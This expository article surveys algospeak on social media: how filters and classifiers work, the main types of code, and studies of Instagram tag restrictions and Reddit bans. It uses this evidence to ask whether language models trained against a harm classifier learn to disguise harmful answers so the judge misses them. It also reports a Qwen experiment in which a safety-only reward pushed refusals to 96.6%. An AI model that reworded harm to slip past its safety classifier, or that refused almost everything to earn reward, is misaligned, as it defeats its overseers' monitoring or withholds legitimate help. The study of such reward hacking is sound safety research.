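# Coded language under content moderation, and what it predicts about language models trained against classifiers

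## What are coded language, moderation filters and classifier-based rewards?

Coded language is wording that a writer chooses so that intended readers understand a meaning that outsiders or filters miss. Much of it on social media is a response to content moderation, in which platforms check posts against their rules and remove, hide or demote those that break them. Software usually makes the first check. The Oversight Board (2024), which reviews moderation decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes automated classifiers that leave a post up, take it down or send it to a human reviewer.

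A classifier here is a program that scores a text for harm and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, also use classifiers to score a model's answers, and train the model to give answers that score as harmless. When a classifier screens people's posts, they often change their words but keep their meaning. Whether a language model does the same in training matters because a model that learned to hide harm from its classifier would look safe on every measure that relied on that classifier.

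### Coded language and algospeak

Algospeak is coded language used to avoid automated moderation. The best-known example is "unalive", which people write for dying, death or killing on platforms where they expect the plain words to bring a penalty (Dash, 2026, *We are going to kill “unalive”*). Another example, "seggs" for "sex", is a lexical variant, which is an altered spelling that keeps the restricted word's meaning. Many people who write this way post harmless content, such as sex education or discussions of mental health, and want their videos to stay up.

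Dash adds that the penalty may be imaginary, since few users check what happens when they write the plain word. The spread of a code is therefore poor evidence that a filter blocks the word it replaces. Codes also hurt readers who mute posts about a painful subject, because they will see those posts again once writers misspell it.

Ordinary slang differs from algospeak in its motive. People use slang to mark membership of a group or for fun, and they would do so even if nobody filtered anything. The boundary is loose, though, because algospeak can become ordinary vocabulary. Dash has heard people say "unalived" aloud, in conversations that no algorithm was moderating.

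*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) defines algospeak as a way of altering the surface of an expression (its spelling, word choice, sound, grammar or symbols) that keeps the meaning recoverable to the people addressed and makes fully automated moderation less likely to detect it. Encryption is nearly the reverse, because it keeps a message from people who lack the key, while any machine with the key can recover the text. Readers of algospeak recover the meaning from shared context instead of a key, which makes a code more fragile than a cipher. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows the method, as long as the key is safe, but "unalive" loses much of its use against a filter once a moderator has learned it and updated the filter.

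### Three kinds of filter

The simplest filter searches each post for the strings of letters on a list of forbidden words and blocks or masks what it finds. It ignores context, so a list containing "butt" also catches "butter" unless somebody writes an exception. A respelled word passes until somebody adds the new spelling.

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of using a list of forbidden words. In the traditional method, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a written set of rules, and the classifier learns from the labelled texts without seeing the rules. It then gives a new text a higher score the more the text resembles the unsafe examples. The classifier can catch a threat that contains no forbidden word, but it can also miss a new coded expression that resembles nothing in its training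 set. Developers have to retrain it whenever the rules change.

A classifier outputs a score, and somebody has to decide how to use it. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, was a common choice for years. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will stay in service until December 31, 2026. A plug-in for the forum software Discourse compares Perspective's score, which lies between 0 and 1, with a threshold set by the forum's owner. If a draft post scores above the threshold, the plug-in prompts the writer to confirm before posting. The owner can also choose between a standard model and one for severe toxicity. At the default settings, a friendly, affectionate message containing a swear word scores above the threshold on the standard model but not on the severe toxicity model.

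The newest kind of filter is a language model that reads the rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and a text, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Moderators can add a new code to the policy the day they hear of it, without retraining the model. Meta is moving in this general direction. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), it states that its more advanced systems can follow fast-changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. The test results it published with that claim cover scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but not coded language.

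Having a reasoning model read a policy is slow and expensive, and OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. The company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select content for review, and the reasoning model examines only that content. OpenAI tunes the classifiers to miss little, but any coded text they do miss never reaches the reasoning model, which is the most likely to understand it.

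### False alarms and misses

Any filter can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a harmless text that the filter flags, and a miss is a harmful text that it passes. Here is an invented set of 1,000 texts, 100 of them harmful:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 10 (false alarms) | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 100 flagged texts, 90 are harmful, so the filter's precision is 90%. Meta publishes the same ratio for its removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, reports about 91% and 92%, respectively. A filter could reach 100% precision by flagging one blatant post and passing everything else, so these figures don't measure how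 much harmful content Meta's systems miss.

An operator can trade one mistake for the other by moving the threshold. A lower threshold flags more harmful texts but also more harmless ones. The better threshold depends on whose definition of harm the operator has adopted. Qwen3Guard, a family of open safety classifiers, labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator chooses whether to count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) compared the two modes by F1, a score out of 100 that both kinds of mistake lower. On a set of prompts with strict labels, the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On a set with permissive labels, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

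Some harmful texts score too low for any practical threshold to catch. A threshold low enough to flag a harmful text that scores 0.02 would also flag a great deal of harmless writing. A classifier's blind spot consists of the kinds of harmful text that it confidently classifies as safe, and a successful code expresses harmful content in a form that falls within that blind spot.

### Training a language model on a classifier's score

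A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and replies by drawing from that distribution. Researchers call the model in training the policy, which here means the distribution, not a platform's written rules. Reinforcement learning changes the distribution according to the rewards that the model's answers receive. A classifier-based reward comes from a classifier, called a judge, that scores answers for harm.

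Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained two small chat models this way, using a commercial classifier called Jev as the judge. At each of 300 steps, the model answered 32 prompts eight times each. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the pool. For these, the reward was one minus Jev's probability that the answer was harmful, so an answer with a 2% probability of harm got 0.98. For the other prompts, the reward was higher the less the answer looked like a refusal. The training algorithm then compared the eight rewards for each prompt, making the answers that scored above the group's average somewhat more likely and the others somewhat less likely. If all eight rewards were the same, that prompt did not change the model.

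The classifier's only feedback to the model is a number. Training therefore reinforces an answer that scores 0.98 because it is harmless exactly as much as one that scores 0.98 because the classifier got it wrong.

Developers can also use a pass-or-fail reward. In one variant, Lee and colleagues gave one point to any answer with a probability of harm below 50% and zero to the rest, so an answer at 49% received the same reward as one at 1%.

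Training on reward alone can pull a model toward whatever the judge scores well, at the expense of fluent or useful writing. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from, and it is large when the policy often produces answers that the starting model would almost never have given. A coefficient sets the penalty's weight. Lee and colleagues used 0.001 in their main runs and 0.01 in two others. An exact formula gives the policy that best balances reward against the penalty, which is the starting model with its probabilities shifted toward high-reward answers.

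Rewards of this sort are in current use, usually mixed with others, and an experiment by the Qwen Team shows why. The team first gave a small model one point whenever Qwen3Guard labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and zero otherwise. With the model's separate reasoning switched off, the share of answers that another classifier, WildGuard, rated safe rose from 64.7% to 100%, but refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, because refusing was the surest way to earn the point. When the team added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, refusals fell to 5.3% and WildGuard still rated 98.1% of the answers safe. A much larger Qwen model rated 86.5% of the same system's answers safe, so the measured amount of remaining harm depended heavily on the grader. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a similar mixture,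 with points from Qwen3Guard for safe answers and further points for answering sensitive questions instead of refusing them.

### From people to models

A model trained against a classifier can earn a high score by becoming harmless or by refusing nearly everything. It could also keep the harmful content but reword it so that the classifier passes it. People under moderation have done the same. For example, one study followed Instagram users as they respelled eating-disorder tags that the platform had restricted. This report examines the inference that a model rewarded for passing a classifier may also learn to change the words and keep the meaning.

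Testing it requires two quantities. The missed amount is the fraction of all texts that are harmful and pass the classifier. The missed share is the fraction of harmful texts that pass. Suppose the table above describes a model before training, when 100 of 1,000 texts are harmful and 10 of those pass. After training, 20 of 1,000 are harmful and 8 of those pass. The missed amount has fallen from 1% to 0.8%, but the missed share has risen from 10% to 40%.

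In this pattern, called concentration, the classifier misses a larger share of the harmful texts but no more of them in total, because the harm it can catch falls faster than the harm it can't. In the example, training removed 78 of the 90 harmful texts that the classifier could catch but only 2 of the 10 that it could not. This can happen even if the model has not learned to hide anything.

In escape, the missed amount rises because harm moves into forms the classifier does not detect. If the trained model had produced 30 harmful texts and 20 of them had passed, the missed amount would have doubled to 2% and the missed share would have reached 67%. Someone who watched only the classifier's output could hardly tell the two outcomes apart, since the number of harmful texts it flags drops from 90 to 12 under concentration and from 90 to 10 under escape. The missed share also rises in both cases,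 so only the missed amount distinguishes them.

The comparison with algospeak suggests that we should expect escape. But escape does not prove that a code exists, because harm can also move to subjects that the classifier handles badly, without any change in wording.

If a platform removes everything it flags, the missed amount matters more, because that is the harm its users can still encounter. The missed share matters more to an auditor who inspects only flagged texts. If that share is 40%, the auditor never sees 40% of the remaining harm.

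The terms concentration and escape come from Lee and colleagues, who measure them more narrowly. They count only the harmful answers that the judge passes with high confidence, divide by the number of answers to harmful prompts instead of the number of all texts, and use the term escape only when the rise is statistically significant.

Either way, someone or something other than the judge has to determine which texts are harmful. Lee and colleagues used two other models, which they kept out of the reward, and had people label a sample. A change in how texts are reviewed can also change the number counted as harmful, even if the texts stay the same. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that the prevalence of several kinds of violating content had risen on its platforms, and attributed most of the rise to changes in how it trained its reviewers and ran their reviews.

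## How do people make codes that readers understand and filters miss?

Some ways of hiding a word from a filter make it much harder to read than others do. The writer also has to guess what the filter detects, because platforms publish their rules but rarely say which words count against a post.

### Types of code

In June 2022, researchers preparing to interview TikTok creators collected 70 English examples of algospeak from news articles and social media posts. Jan Fillies and Adrian Paschke later sorted such examples into seven types, which Fillies and colleagues also used in their experiments. The table illustrates the types with common, harmless examples.

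| Type | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Respelling into a non-word | Swaps letters for digits or symbols | "str8" for "straight" |
| Respelling into another word | Changes letters so that a different real word results | "fork" for a swear word |
| Sound-alike | Spells the word as it sounds | "seggs" for "sex" |
| Abbreviation | Keeps only some of the letters | "SA" for "sexual assault" |
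| Emoji | Replaces the word with a picture | a tooth for "white" |
| Paraphrase | Describes the thing without naming it | "opposite of love" for "hate" |
| Repurposed word | Gives an existing word a second meaning | "accountant" for "sex worker" |

The types overlap in practice. Yates (2024), in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, interviewed Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist who studies this language on TikTok. One of Calhoun's examples is the corn emoji for "porn", which combines a rhyme with a picture. Another is the word "white", which some users avoid because they believe any mention of race will count against them. Besides the tooth, they write "blank google doc" or "8.5x11", the size in inches of American printer paper. So many objects are white that nobody could complete a list of replacements for the word.

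People also choose where to put the code. The 19 TikTok creators interviewed in 2022 thought the platform mainly checked written text, so they mostly coded their captions, hashtags and on-screen words. Some suspected that software also checked the audio, so they said the coded words aloud too. Chinese video creators often code the captions but not the speech. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, studied videos whose captions replace a sensitive Chinese character with Latin letters that hint at its pronunciation. The narrator says the word normally, so viewers with the sound on hardly have to decode anything.

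### How a code spreads

A reader who has never seen "seggs" can sound it out. Nothing in the word "accountant" points to sex work, so a reader has to learn that meaning from someone else or work it out from the rest of the post. The less a code resembles the original word, the more it depends on knowledge the writer and reader already share.

Fillies and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Herbert Clark's theory of conversation as a joint activity. In this theory, people understand each other by drawing on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. Clark also distinguished the people a speaker addresses from bystanders who overhear, and in algospeak the bystander is a machine. Clark and a co-author proposed that speakers and listeners try to limit the total work it takes to understand each other. A new code adds work because each reader must decipher it, while a familiar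 one adds almost none. Writers therefore have good reason to copy codes instead of inventing them.

Codes often begin by accident or as jokes. "Unalive" came from a meme before TikTok creators adopted it, according to an interview with the linguist Adam Aleksic in Reuters' *Algospeak*. "Le dollar bean" began as "le$bean", a respelling of "lesbian". Calhoun told Yates that TikTok's text-to-speech voice read the dollar sign aloud, a lesbian couple posted a video with the result, and lesbian users adopted the phrase to describe themselves. Nobody planned the final phrase, and it would puzzle anyone who had missed the joke.

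Once a code marks membership of a group, people use it as they would ordinary slang. Calhoun and Fawcett, in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, found that people had copied these habits even in posts that ran little risk of removal, as creative play, social comment or a signal of political sympathy. Restricting a word can also make its substitute the normal term. *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* raises this concern about mental health vocabulary. It found that a search for a coded mental health term brought up posts even on Tellmi, a support app where human moderators check what users post. The posts were harmless, and the moderators had apparently accepted the word.

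Moderators are also more likely to notice a code once it is popular. Several of the interviewed creators believed that TikTok's software could already detect the common respellings, and they had switched to new words, emoji and gestures. Instagram users similarly made their respelled tags more elaborate over time.

### The trade-off between passing and being understood

A writer could defeat any filter by typing random letters, but no reader would understand the post. Fillies and colleagues put this trade-off into mathematical form. Let d be the amount of alteration, such as the number of words in a sentence that the writer has changed. They model the fraction of readers who recover the meaning as

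U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

This is a falling S-curve. It stays close to 1 while the alteration is slight, passes through one half when d equals β, and levels off near 0. The number α sets how steeply it falls. The midpoint β is higher for readers who share a lot of context with the writer, since they can understand a more heavily altered post, and a higher β moves the whole curve to the right. A second curve, D(d), gives the probability that the filter flags the post. It has the same shape because more alteration makes the meaning harder for the filter to detect.

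A writer who wants to reach people without being caught will look for the amount of alteration that maximizes U(d) × (1 − D(d)). How large this product can get depends mostly on whether readers still understand the post when it is altered enough to pass the filter. Suppose that α is 2 for both curves, that readers reach their midpoint at four altered words, and that the filter reaches its midpoint at two. With three altered words, 88% of readers understand the post and it has an 88% chance of passing, so the product is about 78%. If the midpoints are swapped, the product is at most about 1.4%.

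To test the model, the team wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and kept only wording that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, correctly identified as false. GPT-4o then picked the six words in each sentence that contributed most to its judgment. A researcher altered each sentence with each of the seven types of code at five levels, from about 10% to about 50% of its words, starting with the most important word. This produced 700 altered sentences (20 × 7 × 5).

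Seven language models, ranging from small open ones to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, then served as both filters and readers. As filters, they decided whether each sentence contained misinformation. As readers, they tried to restore the altered words, and a restoration counted as correct only if it was at least 95% similar to the original. No people took part as readers, so the comprehension results apply only to models.

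For GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, it took about 2.7 code words (the team's name for repurposed words) to halve detection, but only 0.85 to halve comprehension. With a single code word, the model recovered the meaning in about 40% of cases. An appendix to the paper gives the detection figure as 3.7 instead of 2.7, but either way comprehension falls well before detection does.

By these figures, a writer is unlikely to get a coded sentence past the filter and still be understood. On the fitted curve, a sentence with one code word has about a 7% chance of passing. Multiplying that by the 40% chance that a reader restores the word gives about a 3% chance of both. With four code words, 80% of the sentences passed, but the fitted comprehension curve is close to zero. As code words were added, all seven models failed to recover the words' meaning before they failed to detect the misinformation.

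Respelling had nearly the opposite problem. GPT-4o-mini could restore most respelled words at every level, but it still flagged over 80% of the sentences when the respelling was heaviest. The usual substitutions, such as a digit for the letter it resembles, are so well known that they hid little from a language model. Some other models were much worse at restoring the respelled words, and the S-curve fitted the respelling results poorly, so we shouldn't assume that all machines read respelled words easily.

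The broader pattern was more consistent, with detection falling significantly as alteration increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and type of code, and comprehension in 33. The models could often flag a sentence full of emoji but not restore the words behind them. The team suggests that a filter may react to an unusual pattern without decoding it. If so, a writer can make a post unreadable and still have it flagged.

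How far this applies to people depends on how much they know of the context the models lacked. A researcher made up the replacements for the experiment, so no reader could have learned them from a community. That makes it a fair test of a newly invented code but a poor test of "unalive", which millions of people now read without effort. The team's theory predicts that experienced readers would have a midpoint much further to the right. Restoring the exact word is also a stricter test than understanding what a sentence is about. The low score for code words is better read as a measure of how much readers need shared context to understand them.

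There is little direct evidence on human readers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), 20 participants judged 94% of texts with small changes, such as repeated words or altered verbs, to be understandable and to have the same meaning, compared with 39% for changes more likely to damage the meaning. But the participants saw each original beside its altered version, and the changes weren't designed as codes. The result shows at most that readers tolerate small changes more readily than large ones.

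People who publish for a living describe the same trade-off. The comedian Alex Pearlman, who has millions of followers, told BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) about switching to "the Island Man" for the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein after TikTok removed several videos. Pearlman complained that much of the audience would not know who that was. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which works in 32 languages, alters words with symbols, numbers and asterisks instead. Its audience development manager, Erika Marzano, explained in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that the team avoids substitute words because they can be specific to one language, culture or group. A broadcaster with a scattered audience can't count on shared references, so it has to stay close to the original spelling.

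### What writers know about the filter

In the mathematical model, a writer knows roughly how the filter responds to each amount of alteration, but most people don't. A creator can see that a video failed, but not whether a filter demoted it or viewers found it dull. Many of the creators interviewed in 2022 had formed their ideas about the filter by trial and error or by watching what others avoided. Researchers call such beliefs folk theories, meaning informal explanations of how an algorithm works that people act on without being able to check them. *Among the New Words* notes that without a public list of banned words, creators also avoid words close to the ones they suspect.

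YouTube told BBC News that it has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok gave similar answers. These companies have an interest in appearing open, so their denials don't prove that no such lists exist. A better test is to compare the words people alter with an outside measure of which words are risky.

Zhao attempted this with 200,913 Chinese film-recap videos from 96 YouTube channels. In these videos, a narrator retells a film's plot, usually with captions. The genre is full of killings, crime and police, which makes it a good place to look for codes but not a typical sample of online speech. Most of the channels were also on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they usually had far more followers. Zhao therefore assumes that the creators had Douyin's moderation in mind rather than YouTube's.

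Software extracted the captions, a version of GPT-4o proposed likely altered words, and Zhao checked the proposals by hand to produce a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained at least one of these terms. These counts are lower bounds because the dictionary covers only Latin letters standing in for Chinese characters, and leaves out emoji, omitted words and substitute words.

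Most creators used codes sparingly. They altered words about killing most often, but still only 5.5% of the time in their captions. For superlatives and similar words, such as "most" and "first", the rate was 1.8%. If a platform really removed videos for these words, the creators risked removal the great majority of the times they used them.

Zhao then restored the original words in a 5% sample of the text and ran it through Cizhua and Check51, two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky words before posting. Creators had altered 171 words in the sample, and neither tool flagged 110 of them (64.3%) in their original form. The tools also raised thousands of flags on words that creators had left unaltered. The words creators chose to alter therefore matched poorly with the words the tools flagged. Because the tools checked the original words, the 64.3% doesn't measure how well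 codes evade detection.

The creators may be right and the tools wrong, since neither tool is Douyin's own filter. Zhao warns that their results may miss real risks or overstate them to make the tools seem useful. But Douyin's vice president, Liang Li, said that the word restrictions apply to online selling and not to ordinary users. Liang described the need for terms such as "mi" (the word for rice, which people write for "money") as a rumour spread by unofficial guides to the platform. Douyin has also said that it can moderate sensitive words even when people alter them. If both statements are true, many of the codes are unnecessary and the rest may not work. Creators kept using them anyway, which Zhao attributes to a lack of trust in the platform.

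Money complicates the picture. Some creators break off the story to promote a product under a deal with a brand, and Zhao expected them to be more careful in these videos because they had more to lose. In fact, the overall alteration rate was 1.26 percentage points lower in videos with such an embedded advertisement, after allowing for caption length and the size of the channel's following. Among the 189 most frequently altered terms, it was 3.1 points lower. (One sentence in the paper describes this second difference as an increase, but the coefficient is negative.)

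The average hides a split between topics, which appears when the videos with advertisements are set beside others that the same channels posted on the same day:

| Topic of the word | Altered in videos with an advertisement | Altered in same-day videos without one |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Blood | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Killing | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Police | 1.3% | 3.3% |

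China's advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and Douyin warns sellers about them. Creators altered superlatives more often in the videos where that rule was most likely to apply, which suggests that creators respond to a clear rule when they have one. Zhao has no explanation for why they altered words about killing, drugs and police less often, and only 498 of the videos contained an advertisement, so the finding needs repeating on a larger sample.

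The dictionary also contains very few politically forbidden terms. According to Zhao, creators avoid those subjects altogether because the penalty would be too severe to risk. Any collection of codes will miss this reaction, since people who avoid a subject produce no codes for it.

The evidence supports Zhao's conclusion that people respond to what they believe about a filter, and that the actual filter matters mainly by shaping those beliefs. People's responses to a false belief can also reinforce it. In 2025, thousands of people posted about a "music festival" in Los Angeles when they meant protests against immigration raids, because they thought platforms were hiding the news. Aleksic told BBC News that there was no evidence of such suppression. Viewers enjoyed being in on the joke and engaged with the coded videos, which then did better than plain ones, and this persuaded people that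 the censorship was real.

But beliefs about moderation do have some basis. BBC News lists several cases in which platforms quietly limited what users saw. For example, leaked documents from 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress posts by users it considered ugly or poor, and by disabled and LGBTQ+ users. Meta openly reduced the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025. ISD's *Off Limits* (2025), a study of TikTok's handling of sexual violence in four languages, found that the platform had blocked some terms completely, which may have cut off legitimate discussion along with abuse. Users who have experienced real restrictions may reasonably suspect that there are others.

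Rewire News Group reported on a Slovak study of 450 Instagram posts from nine sex education accounts, which found no significant difference in likes and shares between posts with algospeak and posts without it. This result does not support the belief that coding a post wins it more attention. However, the sample of accounts is small, and educators may save their codes for the riskiest posts, so equal engagement could hide a real benefit.

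### Why coded does not mean harmful

People who use codes in harmless posts are often reacting to false alarms, either on their own posts or on others they have heard about. One of the creators interviewed in 2022 made educational videos about sexual assault. The creator recalled that TikTok removed a video containing the word "harassment" as if it were harassing somebody, but allowed the subject when the word was partly masked. Another reported that a video on LGBTQ+ issues reached viewers only on the eleventh attempt, with a lot of algospeak in it. These are the creators' own accounts, and outsiders cannot check TikTok's reasons.

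Sex educators describe similar habits elsewhere. In 2024, researchers interviewed 15 of them in the United States and found misspellings, code words and complete avoidance of certain terms. In *Perspectives of Young People on Social Media-Based Sexuality Education*, young people in China reported that feminist educators replaced sensitive words with symbols or words that sound the same. TikTok's guidelines expressly allow sex education, but ISD found that the platform appeared to enforce them inconsistently, so educators who follow the rules may still face moderation.

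Calhoun told Yates that people of all backgrounds coded their language, but that those who expressed the most fear of suppression came mainly from marginalised groups. Many of the examples in that research came from creators who were Black, transgender or queer. TikTok publishes no statistics that would show whether it removes these groups' posts more often, so there is better evidence that they fear suppression than that they are suppressed more.

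Coded wording can defeat the purpose of posting health advice. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, which concerns advice for people who use drugs, warns that such wording can make the information less clear and harder for the intended readers to find. Someone who searches for help using the ordinary word will miss a post that avoids it.

None of this evidence shows what proportion of coded posts is harmless. The 2022 interview study found its participants by searching for well-known codes and excluded videos with graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism, so its sample could hardly have included many harmful speakers. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) started instead with 1,755 potentially harmful videos that had appeared in teenagers' feeds on Douyin and Kwai, another Chinese video app. At least 11% had coded terms in their titles, captions or speech.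 Harmful speakers therefore use codes too, although the researchers found no such terms in most of the videos.

The chance that a coded post is harmful differs between codes and depends on how many harmful and harmless users each code has, which neither study measured. A moderator who treats "unalive" as a sign of harm, for instance, will remove suicide prevention posts by people who chose the word because they feared the plain one would get their posts removed.

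## Does the harm survive when the words change?

Platforms usually restrict a word to reduce some harm, but a drop in the word's use doesn't prove that the harm fell too. To find out whether it did, researchers have to track the word's substitutes as well as the word itself.

The fullest attempt to answer this question concerns eating disorders on Instagram. In early 2012, journalists criticized Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr for hosting posts that present eating disorders as a way of life instead of an illness, and by May all three companies had announced measures against such posts. Instagram's measures applied to hashtags, the labels starting with # that people add to posts so others can find them. Instagram stopped showing search results for some tags and put a warning and links to sources of help in front of the results for others. People could still post with both kinds of tag.

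### The restricted tags and their variants

In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They started with 17 restricted tags and found 672 lexical variants of them, about 40 per tag. One tag had 107 variants, according to Georgia Tech's press release, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*.

The team measured each variant's edit distance from its root, which is the number of letters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. The distance from "sex" to "seggs", for instance, is three. Variants moved further from their roots over time, toward more elaborate spellings. The team called its measure of this trend momentum, and it averaged 1.3. Users may have been keeping ahead of the restrictions, or they may have been copying and embellishing each other's spellings for fun, and edit distance alone can't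 show which.

The restrictions made people use the restricted words less. Use of the banned tags fell by between 13% and 78%, with a mean of 52%, and there were 70% fewer posts with variants than with roots. But some families of variants grew far larger than their roots. Posts with variants also drew 30.6% more likes and 15.1% more comments than posts with roots, and appeared more often with tags about self-harm.

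These averages hide a large difference between the two kinds of restriction. The paper lists the number of posts for each root and for its variants. The sums below, from those counts, are this reference's own calculation and not a result of the team's:

| Restriction | Uses of roots | Uses of variants | Variants as a share of all uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search blocked | about 124,000 | about 594,000 | 83% |
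| Warning only | about 6.32 million | about 1.34 million | 17% |
| All 17 tags | about 6.44 million | about 1.93 million | 23% |

Variants make up about five in six uses where Instagram blocked the search, but about one in six where it only showed a warning. The bottom row reproduces the team's figure of 70% fewer posts with variants, which arises because nearly all the root posts belong to tags that people could still search for.

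The most likely explanation is that people respell a tag when it stops working. A blocked tag no longer leads anyone to the post, while a tag with a warning still does. But this was not an experiment. Instagram chose which tags to block, and it may have picked those with the most determined users.

The counts are also rough. A post with a root and three variants counts four times. The data include posts from before the restrictions, when users had no reason to avoid the roots, which lowers the variants' share, while accidental misspellings raise it. Only large errors could close the gap between 17% and 83%, but the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

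The 83% means that a filter matching only the blocked spellings would have caught about a sixth of the tagging that Instagram was trying to restrict. It doesn't measure the share of harmful posts that the filter would have missed, because nobody graded all these posts for harm, and a respelled tag can appear on a post about recovery.

### Did the users get worse, or did the milder ones leave?

Georgia Tech said in its headline announcing these results that banning words "makes it worse", and reported that the new tags had driven up participation and support by as much as 30%. The numbers don't support such a strong claim, because the 30% is a difference in likes per post. If there were 70% fewer variant posts than root posts, and each drew 30.6% more likes on average, the variant posts together drew only about 39% as many likes as the root posts.

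The greater severity of the posts could reflect a change in the users, if people started posting more extreme material once Instagram restricted their tags. It could also reflect selection, if the restriction put off the milder users and left the most committed ones. Suppose that 100 people use a tag and 10 of them post about self-harm. A restriction leads 80 of the other 90 to give up, but only 2 of the 10 who post about self-harm. Of the 18 people left, 8 post about self-harm. That is 44%, up from 10%, although nobody has become more extreme.

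Chancellor and colleagues found little overlap between users of the roots and users of the variants, which favours selection as the explanation. If the same people had changed their tags and then grown more extreme, many of the variant users should have used the roots earlier. On this reading, the restriction left a more severe minority visible, much as concentration leaves the harm that a classifier was worst at catching. The small overlap also makes it doubtful that most users simply switched spellings, which is what the press release implies.

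However, the overlap is between accounts rather than people. Gerrard (2018) found in *Beyond the hashtag* that people in these communities told their followers about back-up accounts in case they lost their main one. Someone who came back under another name would look like a new user. Selection also can't explain the families of variants that outgrew their roots, because it only removes people. Newcomers probably account for part of that growth, because Instagram was growing quickly and someone who joined in 2013 could have learned the respelled tag as the normal one.

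A better test would follow the same people before and after a restriction and compare them with similar people it didn't affect. Researchers have done this on Reddit.

### What happened when Reddit closed forums

In June 2015 Reddit closed a subreddit (one of its forums) that existed to ridicule fat people, and in August it closed a racist one. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, followed 22,211 users of the first and 3,347 users of the second. They matched each with a user who had not posted in the closed forums but did post in others that members of the closed ones frequented. The matched users had similar account ages, numbers of posts and scores from other users' votes. The researchers then compared the change in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Anything that affected all of Reddit should change both groups equally and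 cancel out.

To measure hate speech, the researchers used software to pick out the 100 words most characteristic of each forum before the ban. They then read examples of each word in use and kept only those people mostly used for hate speech, which left 18 for the first forum and 23 for the second.

| | Fat-shaming forum | Racist forum |
|---|---|---|
| Users who became inactive (matched users) | 21% (10%) | 19% (16%) |
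| Users who deleted their account (matched users) | 12% (11%) | 21% (13%) |
| Change in hate words, checked list | −91% | −81% |
| Change in characteristic words, full list | −82% | −59% |

The last two rows give the change in the gap between the forum's users and the matched users. The researchers also checked whether the hate speech had moved elsewhere on Reddit. They found 1,201 forums where users of the fat-shaming forum had at least doubled their activity, and 275 where users of the racist forum had done so. Neither the newcomers nor the existing members of those forums used significantly more hate words after the ban. Some users set up copies of the closed forums, but Reddit closed those too or they died out within weeks.

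The method behind these results, which look much better than Instagram's, could hardly have detected substitutes like those Chancellor and colleagues found there. The word lists came from posts written before the ban, so a user who switched to a new code would count as reformed. A study of Instagram that counted only the original blocked tags would have reported a mean fall of 52% and no variants. Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that their lists miss hate speech that uses other words.

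In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) raise another problem: earlier studies of Reddit's bans included posts from the forums that were closed. Someone who posted slurs in one of these forums and wrote politely everywhere else would show a large fall in slurs after the ban without having changed their behavior. Reddit does host fewer slurs as a result, but the fall is little evidence of whether people behave differently.

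Di Lizia and Shevchenko studied a larger ban. On June 29, 2020, Reddit changed its rules on hateful content and closed about 2,000 forums without suspending their users. Di Lizia and Shevchenko identified about 189,000 people who had commented in the larger of these forums earlier that year. Using about 1.8 billion comments from 2020, they compared what these people wrote in the rest of Reddit with what everyone else wrote there. After the ban, these people used about 20% fewer slurs per comment outside the closed forums.

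The researchers had nearly every comment, so they could check whether the fall came from people moving to politer forums or from the worst users leaving. They compared each person's comments in a forum before the ban with that person's later comments in the same forum. Separately, they compared affected users with other people in the same discussion. Most of the fall remained in both comparisons, so the affected users had changed how they wrote, and the other two explanations account for little of the result. Stricter moderation can't explain it either, because it would have affected everyone in a discussion.

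Di Lizia and Shevchenko counted slurs with a dictionary that includes common respellings. They concede that users could have invented more elaborate ones but doubt this happened on a large scale, because the ban was sudden and people would have struggled to agree on new words. They also looked at how often former users of the closed forums replied to each other elsewhere on Reddit. These replies jumped in the week after the ban and then returned to their previous trend, so there was no sign that the groups had re-formed.

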